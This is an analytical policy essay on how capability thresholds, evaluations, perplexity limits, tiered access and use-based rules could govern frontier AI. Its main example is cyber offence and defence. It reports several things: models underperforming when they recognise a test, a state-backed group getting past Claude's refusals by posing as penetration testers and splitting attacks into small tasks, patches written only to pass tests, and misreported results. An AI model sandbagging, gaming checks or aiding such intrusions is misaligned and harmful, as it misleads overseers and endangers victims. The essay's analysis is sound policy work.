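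Whether saturation matters depends on where the legal line is. If a law covers models that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, a near-perfect score on such tasks is strong evidence that the law covers a model. But the same score would not help a regulator apply a line at 100 hours. It would also help little under the EU's AI Act, which compares each model with the most advanced ones, because two models of very different ability can both score close to 100%.

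### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may fail a task only because the testers stopped it too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of up to 12 models by AISI researchers, measured this effect by comparing scores at the token budgets testers typically use with scores at larger ones.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
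|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models. The study could not find the full effect for hacking because all ten models that attempted the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and three of the five in the network exercise were still improving at 100 million. The newer Mythos Preview was an exception, as its progress levelled off after it had completed a high number of steps, but not all of them. The published scores for most of the others are therefore minimums.

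Newer models tend to gain more from a large budget. A regulator who keeps using the same small budget will therefore underestimate new models more than old ones, even though new models are more likely to have unfamiliar abilities.

Scores also depend on what testers tell the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when testers told them whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when testers didn't. Whether testers should give this feedback depends on the danger they are testing for. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, so feedback is realistic in a cyber test. An amateur who follows a model's instructions for making a toxin may have no safe way to check the result.

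Software around the model can raise scores too. *Beyond Training* points out that a model with modest ability can become a powerful agent once developers give it tools and persistent memory. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined attacker might do better.

Giving a model every advantage makes results hard to compare. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-running set of cyber tasks so that it can compare them over time, and accepts that this understates their ability. A regulator applying a fixed threshold, such as the ability to take over a company network, should give the model as much computing time as a serious attacker could afford. A modest token limit makes more sense for a threshold set relative to the frontier, provided every model gets the same one.

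A test result can also go out of date when a developer trains the model further. AISI's second round of tests involved a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. A legal finding that a model is below a threshold could apply only to the version tested, with the tools the testers used. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can train it further, so testers would have to try that themselves before calling the model safe.

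Some models may also score below their true ability. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, and training could lead it to underperform if low scores bring some advantage. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are in a test or in training. Testers can make a test look like ordinary work, or train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. But neither method can prove that a model has no hidden ability, so nobody knows how far scores understate ability.

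Companies have a similar incentive when a high score would bring new duties. A company could run a test with a small token budget and truthfully report a low score. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance for outside audits. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

High scores are therefore much stronger evidence of ability than low scores are of inability. A model that takes over a network in a test must be able to do so, unless the answers had leaked into its training data. But a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because it had too little time, poor tools or a reason to underperform.

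### What ten attempts can prove

Suppose the law sets the threshold at a 20% chance of taking over the network in one attempt. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has an observed rate of 10%, but its true rate could be much higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For one success, the ends of the interval are the values of p that solve these equations:

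Lower end: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.3%

Upper end: (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 45%

At a true rate of 0.3%, a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once. At 45%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding no more than once. The same method gives these intervals for other results:

| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval | Compared with a 20% threshold |
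|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | Could be on either side |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Could be on either side |
| 3 (GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview) | 7% to 65% | Could be on either side |
| 6 (the newer Mythos Preview) | 26% to 88% | Above |

If a regulator had to prove at this level of confidence that a model was above 20%, only the newer Mythos Preview would enter the class. If the developer had to prove that its model was below 20%, all three would enter, and no result from ten attempts could keep a model out, because the developer would need at least 17 failures in a row. The legal status of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview would depend on who has the burden of proof, which none of the definitions of a capability threshold discussed so far specifies.

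A simpler rule would cover every model that succeeds at least twice in ten attempts. But it would wrongly include a model with a true rate of 10% about 26% of the time, and miss a model with a true rate of 30% about 15% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors. Ten successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of 5% to 18%, entirely below the threshold. At 100 million tokens per attempt, however, that test could use up to 10 billion tokens.

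Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model has improved. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes could occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success in Cooling Tower is additional evidence that it was better. Counting completed steps uses more of the information in each attempt, but a line at 22 steps would be hard to justify in law if an attacker gains control of the network only at step 32.

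These intervals cover only the chance variation from repeating the same exercise. A model might succeed 60% of the time on this network and almost never on another, and more repetitions on the first network would not reveal that difference.

The success rate for a single attempt may also be the wrong measure. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If nobody is watching the network, an attacker can keep trying, so a 20% threshold would miss some very dangerous models. On a defended network, the first failure might alert the security team, which would make the single-attempt rate more relevant.

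### Deciding without a clear result

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards designed for models that cross its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

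Under this approach, a model counts as over the line unless it is shown to be below it. That makes sense when a wrong classification means the company adds some unnecessary security and blocks a few harmless biology questions. It would be harder to defend if an inconclusive test kept a useful model off the market indefinitely.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported crossing another of its thresholds, which concerns AI speeding up AI progress. Under the company's policy, the threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

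Five days earlier, METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. So there was already evidence of a substantial speed-up, although Anthropic based its own finding on what it expected next. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong METR's evidence is, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

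A forecast gives a company time to prepare before a dangerous ability appears, but is difficult for a regulator or a court to check. The EU also requires companies to estimate training compute before the main run, but a company chooses how much compute to use, whereas it can only guess what a future model will be able to do. Legislators could let a forecast trigger preparations, such as stronger security, and require test results before restricting a release.

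METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows that a reassuring finding can prove little. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR is right, the conclusion becomes less reliable as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

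### Perplexity as a common limit

Testing separately for every danger is slow and may miss abilities that nobody has thought of. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) therefore proposes a general measure, perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts text. Pachocki treats it as equivalent to the loss that developers already track during training. OpenAI publishes the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity. This is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token.

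Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Small differences matter on this scale, so a legal limit would have to be precise to about 0.01.

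Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as the measure for their proposed limits on superintelligence. They did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

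Perplexity has an important advantage over training compute because it reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which produce a better model with the same compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026), a METR staff member calls perplexity much better than compute for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for slowing development. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls it a natural measure on which to base limits.

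Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, e⁻¹²⁰, but one company's software splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other's into 160. The log-perplexity is 1.0 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, although they predicted the passage equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. For example, dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

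The choice of text is also a problem. OpenAI used a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training, and Mowshowitz notes that the set is small. A regulator would need a shared text that no developer had trained on. If the regulator published it, companies could train on it and lower their scores without making their models generally better, but keeping it secret would make the results harder to check.

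Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published his company's loss figures in response and wants to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks. The first concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Loss measures only the earlier stage. Kaplan compares it with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

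| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objects that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit on the first stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

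Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on the first stage alone would not be enough, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score. That exception is a serious problem for a legal limit, because a company close to the limit would have an incentive to do so. Lorica (2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods and might then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

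Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures, including the share of AI research that AI performs. Perplexity would still be useful alongside these measures as an early filter, much as training compute is now. But the evidence from o3 is a strong reason not to let perplexity alone determine a model's legal class.

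It is also hard to predict when models will reach any given limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and about 0.156 per year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

### Capability indices and task length

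A composite index combines the results of many tests of finished models, so it registers gains from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as a single scale for comparing models over time. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that also underlies some school exams. In its usual form, a model's chance of passing a test item is:

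chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Analysts estimate all the values together, so they can compare two models that took different tests if those tests overlap enough with the ones other models took. They can also add harder tests as old ones saturate.

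The resulting score is still uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, which would include a legal threshold set at 155. The scale also depends on who builds it. Anthropic's internal version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the group. A law that required only "a capability score of 150" would therefore be ambiguous. An index could help the European Commission decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones, but a model specialized in hacking might score low overall and still be dangerous.

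Task-length measures use time, a more intuitive unit. Testers estimate how long human experts need for each task, then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Legislators can understand such a result without knowing statistics, and could write a threshold of eight hours into law.

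The hours are less precise than they look, partly because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's similar measure for software does not isolate length, because its longer tasks also tend to require more specialised knowledge. A model might therefore fail a ten-hour task because it lacks one piece of expertise, even if it could work for that long.

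The two kinds of measure also differ on when progress sped up and by how much. Epoch AI finds that improvement on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while METR's task-length measure shows a 40% acceleration in October of that year. A regulator deciding how often to update a threshold could reach a different answer depending on which measure it used.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would take almost two years to go from 16 minutes, Sonnet 4.5's level in September 2025, to eight hours. But by mid-2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 was solving five of them every time. A legislature that set an eight-hour threshold in late 2025, expecting two years to prepare, would have had less than a year.

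## When the same capability serves different intentions and uses

Even a perfect test of hacking ability would not show who will use a model or why. People must find a software flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so a capability threshold set at finding flaws restricts security engineers and criminals alike. A threshold set at writing working attacks has the same problem, because companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. The restriction may even hurt engineers more, since criminals are more willing to use a stolen account or an illegal copy.

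Developers accept that the same capability can serve different uses. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes cybersecurity as "inherently dual use" and explains that the company's public models block most cyber work for this reason. Cody (2026) goes further in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*: "You can't write a law making a distinction the technology itself doesn't make."

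Laws against computer intrusion distinguish between legitimate and criminal uses of the same capability. A penetration tester and a thief may run the same program against the same bank, but only the thief commits a crime, because he lacks the bank's permission. This distinction is much harder to make with capability thresholds, which apply to a model before the question of permission arises.

### What defenders gained from Glasswing

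Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the best evidence of what defenders lose when a model stays restricted. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Maintainers have patched both. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

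Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By 22 May 2026, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down.

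In November, the security company VulnCheck published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings had appeared since early September, but only 15 of the fixes. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not consider the problems vulnerabilities.

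The figure of 217 understates the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic reported itself, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total. VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic can claim that 94.2% of the findings it has had checked are real when so many turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains this. Its definition counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real, so the rate measures how often a reported flaw exists rather than how often the report was useful.

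In October Anthropic conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. Better models may not solve this problem soon. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws, using the looser safeguards that vetted defenders receive. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw.

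Attackers and defenders thus use the same ability to find flaws, but they do not benefit from it equally. An attacker may need only one flaw, whereas a defender benefits only after someone has written a complete patch and users have installed it. This is a reason to give defenders a strong model some months before everyone else, as Glasswing did, but a poor reason to withhold it from them altogether.

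### Spies who posed as security testers

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the operators got past the model's training to refuse such work by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked.

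Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators had to check the results carefully, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

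The campaign supports the dual-use objection, since a single request from a spy looked the same as one from a tester. Cody infers that no export rule could have prevented it. But the sustained attack eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company banned accounts and notified victims. Anthropic could do this because the model ran on its own servers, where the company could see thousands of requests together. Requests viewed together can reveal patterns that rarely occur in genuine testing, such as simultaneous attacks on a bank, a chemical company and a government agency in several countries.

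A capability threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview would not have covered this model, which Anthropic sold to ordinary customers months before Mythos Preview existed. A threshold low enough to cover this model would have restricted a coding assistant that companies were using for everyday programming. The group also relied mainly on standard open-source testing tools.

### How export controls caught security researchers

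Governments faced the same problem in 2013. The 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added tools for "intrusion software" to their control list because companies were selling spying systems to repressive governments.

The members defined intrusion software by what it does. It avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, then extracts or alters data, or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

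This definition described spyware well, but it also described the products of ordinary security research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser often proves it by writing a short program that exploits it, then sends the browser's maker an explanation. If the maker was in another country, the explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the controls in 2015, researchers and companies warned that they might need a licence to report a flaw or to discuss an ongoing attack with colleagues abroad. As Cody recounts, their opposition forced the department to withdraw the proposal.

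In December 2017 the members revised the list to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded tools that only install updates with the owner's permission.

The United States adopted the revised controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022. Its licence exception allows most exports of these tools, with tighter conditions for government customers in certain countries. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

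The revision kept a technical category for tools that might be dangerous, but made the need for a licence depend on the purpose, customer and destination. That works fairly well for a company that sells a spying system to a police force, because the company knows its customer. But the developer of a general-purpose model may have millions of customers and know very little about most of them.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

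A toy example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a company could offer a strong hacking model to 10,000 users. Ten would each use it to cause $5 million of damage that they could not otherwise cause. The other 9,990 would use it for work such as fixing flaws, each producing a total benefit of $2,000 for themselves and others. A complete ban would prevent $50 million of harm and lose about $20 million of benefit, a net gain of about $30 million.

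In general, for N users of whom a share m is harmful:

net value of a ban = N · [m · H · (1 − s) − (1 − m) · B · (1 − t)]

H is the damage per harmful user, and B is the benefit per legitimate user. If other companies sell an equally good model, s is the share of harmful users who would switch to it, and t is the share of legitimate users who would.

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net value of a ban |
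|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $20 million | +$30 million |
| Two harmful users instead of ten | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |
| Each harmful user does $1 million of damage | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |
| Each legitimate user's work is worth $10,000 | $50 million | $100 million | −$50 million |
| An equal model exists, and 80% of both groups switch to it | $10 million | $4 million | +$6 million |
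| An equal model exists, and 80% of harmful but 20% of legitimate users switch | $10 million | $16 million | −$6 million |

The last two rows show that a ban is not necessarily harmful just because an equally capable model is available elsewhere. If attackers and defenders can switch to that model equally easily, the ban prevents less harm but also hinders defenders less. The ban becomes harmful when attackers switch more readily than defenders. This is plausible because a hospital's security team may need months to get a new supplier approved, while a criminal can open another account in minutes.

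The June 2026 directive against Anthropic left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available. Cody argues that the directive did little for security, because attackers still had a comparable model, and that it deprived American defenders of an important tool. But defenders could use GPT-5.5 too. Both complaints hold fully only if attackers found it easier to switch than defenders did, or if GPT-5.5 was good enough for attacks but not for defence.

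The example treats harm and benefit as independent, but a defender who fixes a flaw also reduces the damage an attacker can do, so a long ban could raise H. A larger problem is that nobody knows m, the share of users who are dangerous. With the original figures, a ban breaks even when m is one in 2,500, and no developer can estimate m that precisely.

### Why some laws prohibit possession

Uncertainty about the share of harmful users (m) matters less when the damage each could cause (H) is very large. If each harmful user could cause $5 billion of damage instead of $5 million, a ban would break even at one harmful user in 2.5 million. A legislator might then reasonably restrict the capability without knowing anything about individual users' intentions.

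The law already bans possession of some dangerous things regardless of the holder's intentions. Under American federal law, knowingly possessing the smallpox virus without government authorisation is a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned to release it. Almost nobody has a legitimate need for the virus, an outbreak could kill millions of people, and punishing the culprit afterwards would not undo it. For biological agents more generally, a neighbouring provision bans possession of any type or quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify.

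The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies much more heavily on purpose. It counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A water company may store many tonnes of chlorine to purify drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army intends to drop it on a town. Unlike a list of named chemicals, the criterion also covers poisons that chemists have not invented yet.

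The treaty relies partly on intent, but it also lists particular chemicals and sets quantities above which states must declare the plants that handle them. For thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can also be made into mustard gas, the threshold is one tonne a year. Inspectors can then compare what a plant holds with what its stated business needs, and use the quantity as evidence of intent.

An AI model stored on a server provides no such evidence, since the same copy can be used to write harmless code for a million people or to attack a power grid. The closest equivalent is the record of how someone uses it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators claimed to be testing clients' systems, but they sent thousands of requests, several per second, targeting many unrelated organisations. A provider could treat that volume as inconsistent with the declared purpose, just as an inspector would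 if a small ink factory held a hundred tonnes of thiodiglycol. The provider can do this only if it keeps and reviews usage records, which is impossible once users run the model on their own computers.

The argument for restricting possession applies better to some AI abilities than to others. Instructions that would let an amateur start a pandemic resemble smallpox, because few people need them and the harm is irreversible. Finding software flaws is more like chlorine, because it has many legitimate users and victims can often repair the damage, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid may kill people. A general-purpose model can have both abilities. A rule on possessing the whole model would then subject everyone who needs it to find software flaws to restrictions appropriate for pandemic instructions.

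### Vetting users

Tiered access avoids that choice by giving vetted users more of a model's ability than the public receives. In the toy example, suppose vetting stops eight of the ten harmful users and wrongly turns away a tenth of the legitimate ones. It prevents $40 million of harm and loses about $2 million of benefit, for a net value of $38 million, compared with $30 million from a complete ban. If vetting stops only two harmful users, the net value falls to $8 million. With these figures, vetting has to stop about 64% of harmful users to do better than a ban.

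Anthropic and OpenAI began with different approaches to access. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI wanted to make its tools widely available to people who verified their identity. The two approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic now has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and is moving the Glasswing members into Specialized Access. Organisations can apply for any tier, and independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access.

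OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, offers Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, which has models specially trained for cybersecurity and is for approved work such as penetration testing. According to OpenAI, individuals must verify their identity, pay for an eligible plan and sign in with a physical security key. They may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and accepts connections only from approved network addresses.

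These checks work well against account theft and anonymity, but they do not establish intent. The spies who posed as security staff might have had more trouble if they had needed documents from a real company, but a state can provide convincing documents, and a real employee can turn criminal. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical fault in its verification process. It removed Blue access from the affected accounts and told their holders to apply again. Vetting is most useful when the provider continues to monitor users and can withdraw access quickly.

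Tiered access can also exclude people who need protection. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and large firms can complete a lengthy approval process more easily than small ones. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its rules on sharing Glasswing findings amid complaints that smaller organisations were at a disadvantage. Congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

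Providers can help more defenders by giving them a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask it to write an attack. This largely removes the need to judge intentions, but a list of flaws in widely used software would also help an attacker. The provider therefore still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code, which is difficult when so much of that code comes from public projects.

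Governments can also screen users. OpenAI agreed in June to let the Trump administration do this, according to Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026). A government has intelligence about foreign spies and criminal groups that no company can match. But if officials reject an applicant on secret grounds, the applicant may be unable to find out why or to appeal.

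Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose putting regulators or an independent body in charge of the whole system. Models for learning would be openly available, more capable research models would require identification, and frontier models would be limited to vetted organisations and purposes. Regulators would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would determine the tier, so "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". A company could not, for example, move a frontier model into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid.

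Tiered access still needs a capability threshold, because someone has to decide which models are too dangerous to offer everyone. Toh and Jain would rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities to set the boundary of the top tier. OpenAI already makes this kind of distinction between its models. Users with Blue access get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red access to get fewer refusals from Astra. Developers also have to assess a model's capabilities before deciding to publish its weights, because vetting users is useless once the weights are public. Toh and Jain cite research in which less than $200 of computing undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model.

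### Regulating uses

A law can regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself. The best argument for this approach is that it punishes thieves without inconveniencing penetration testers, and that it doesn't become outdated when models improve, because legislators never have to measure a model's ability.

However, prosecution works poorly against the most dangerous users. The operators of the 2025 campaign worked for a foreign state that is unlikely to extradite them, and prosecutors can act only after an attack or an attempt. Some countries try to intervene earlier by banning the preparation of an attack. In 2007 Germany made it a crime to obtain or supply a program whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. Security professionals feared that their tools would be illegal, but in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court made clear that a program does not fall under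 the law merely because criminals could use it. That protects security professionals, but it also means the law would almost never cover a general-purpose model, because its maker intends it for many other things.

Use-based rules can also be burdensome. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. The bill's definition of a decision was so broad that a small firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A rule on using AI for hacking could be much narrower. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, there are far more users than developers, so regulating uses can put duties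 on far more people.

They also argue that laws governing users' conduct do nothing about dangers beyond users' control. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, the user may be its victim and will seldom be able to detect the problem.

A duty to prevent computer intrusion needs a capability threshold, although a criminal law against intrusion does not. Suppose a law required providers to watch for customers who attack systems without permission. Applying that duty to every chatbot, including one that can barely write a working program, would be expensive and would expose ordinary users' conversations to inspection for little benefit. A capability threshold could limit the duty to models that would substantially help an attacker. Providers of those models would then have to stop only the uses that the target system's owner had not authorised.

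### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to depend mainly on the company. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing. The rules could range from publishing safety information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options.

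Some proponents of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare these companies with banks. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a medicine seldom changes after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks largely as institutions, because a careless decision elsewhere in the bank can quickly make a sound financial product risky. A frontier developer changes its models often, connects them to other software and uses them in its own work. A spy who stole a secret training method could do great damage even if every released model had passed its tests.

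Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against model-based triggers with o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it. A direct capability test would fix that error, but they warn that it could discourage research. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. A company covered because of its spending doesn't have that reason, since it is covered whatever it finds.

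Regulating the company rather than each model also removes the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major abilities it has discovered, and report separately before a decision likely to produce a large gain in ability, whether it calls the result a new model or an update.

This approach answers part of the dual-use objection because it places duties on a few rich companies and none on the security engineer. It does not specify who should have access to a dangerous model. A developer could comply with every reporting duty and still deny access to all penetration testers or grant it to a front company for spies.

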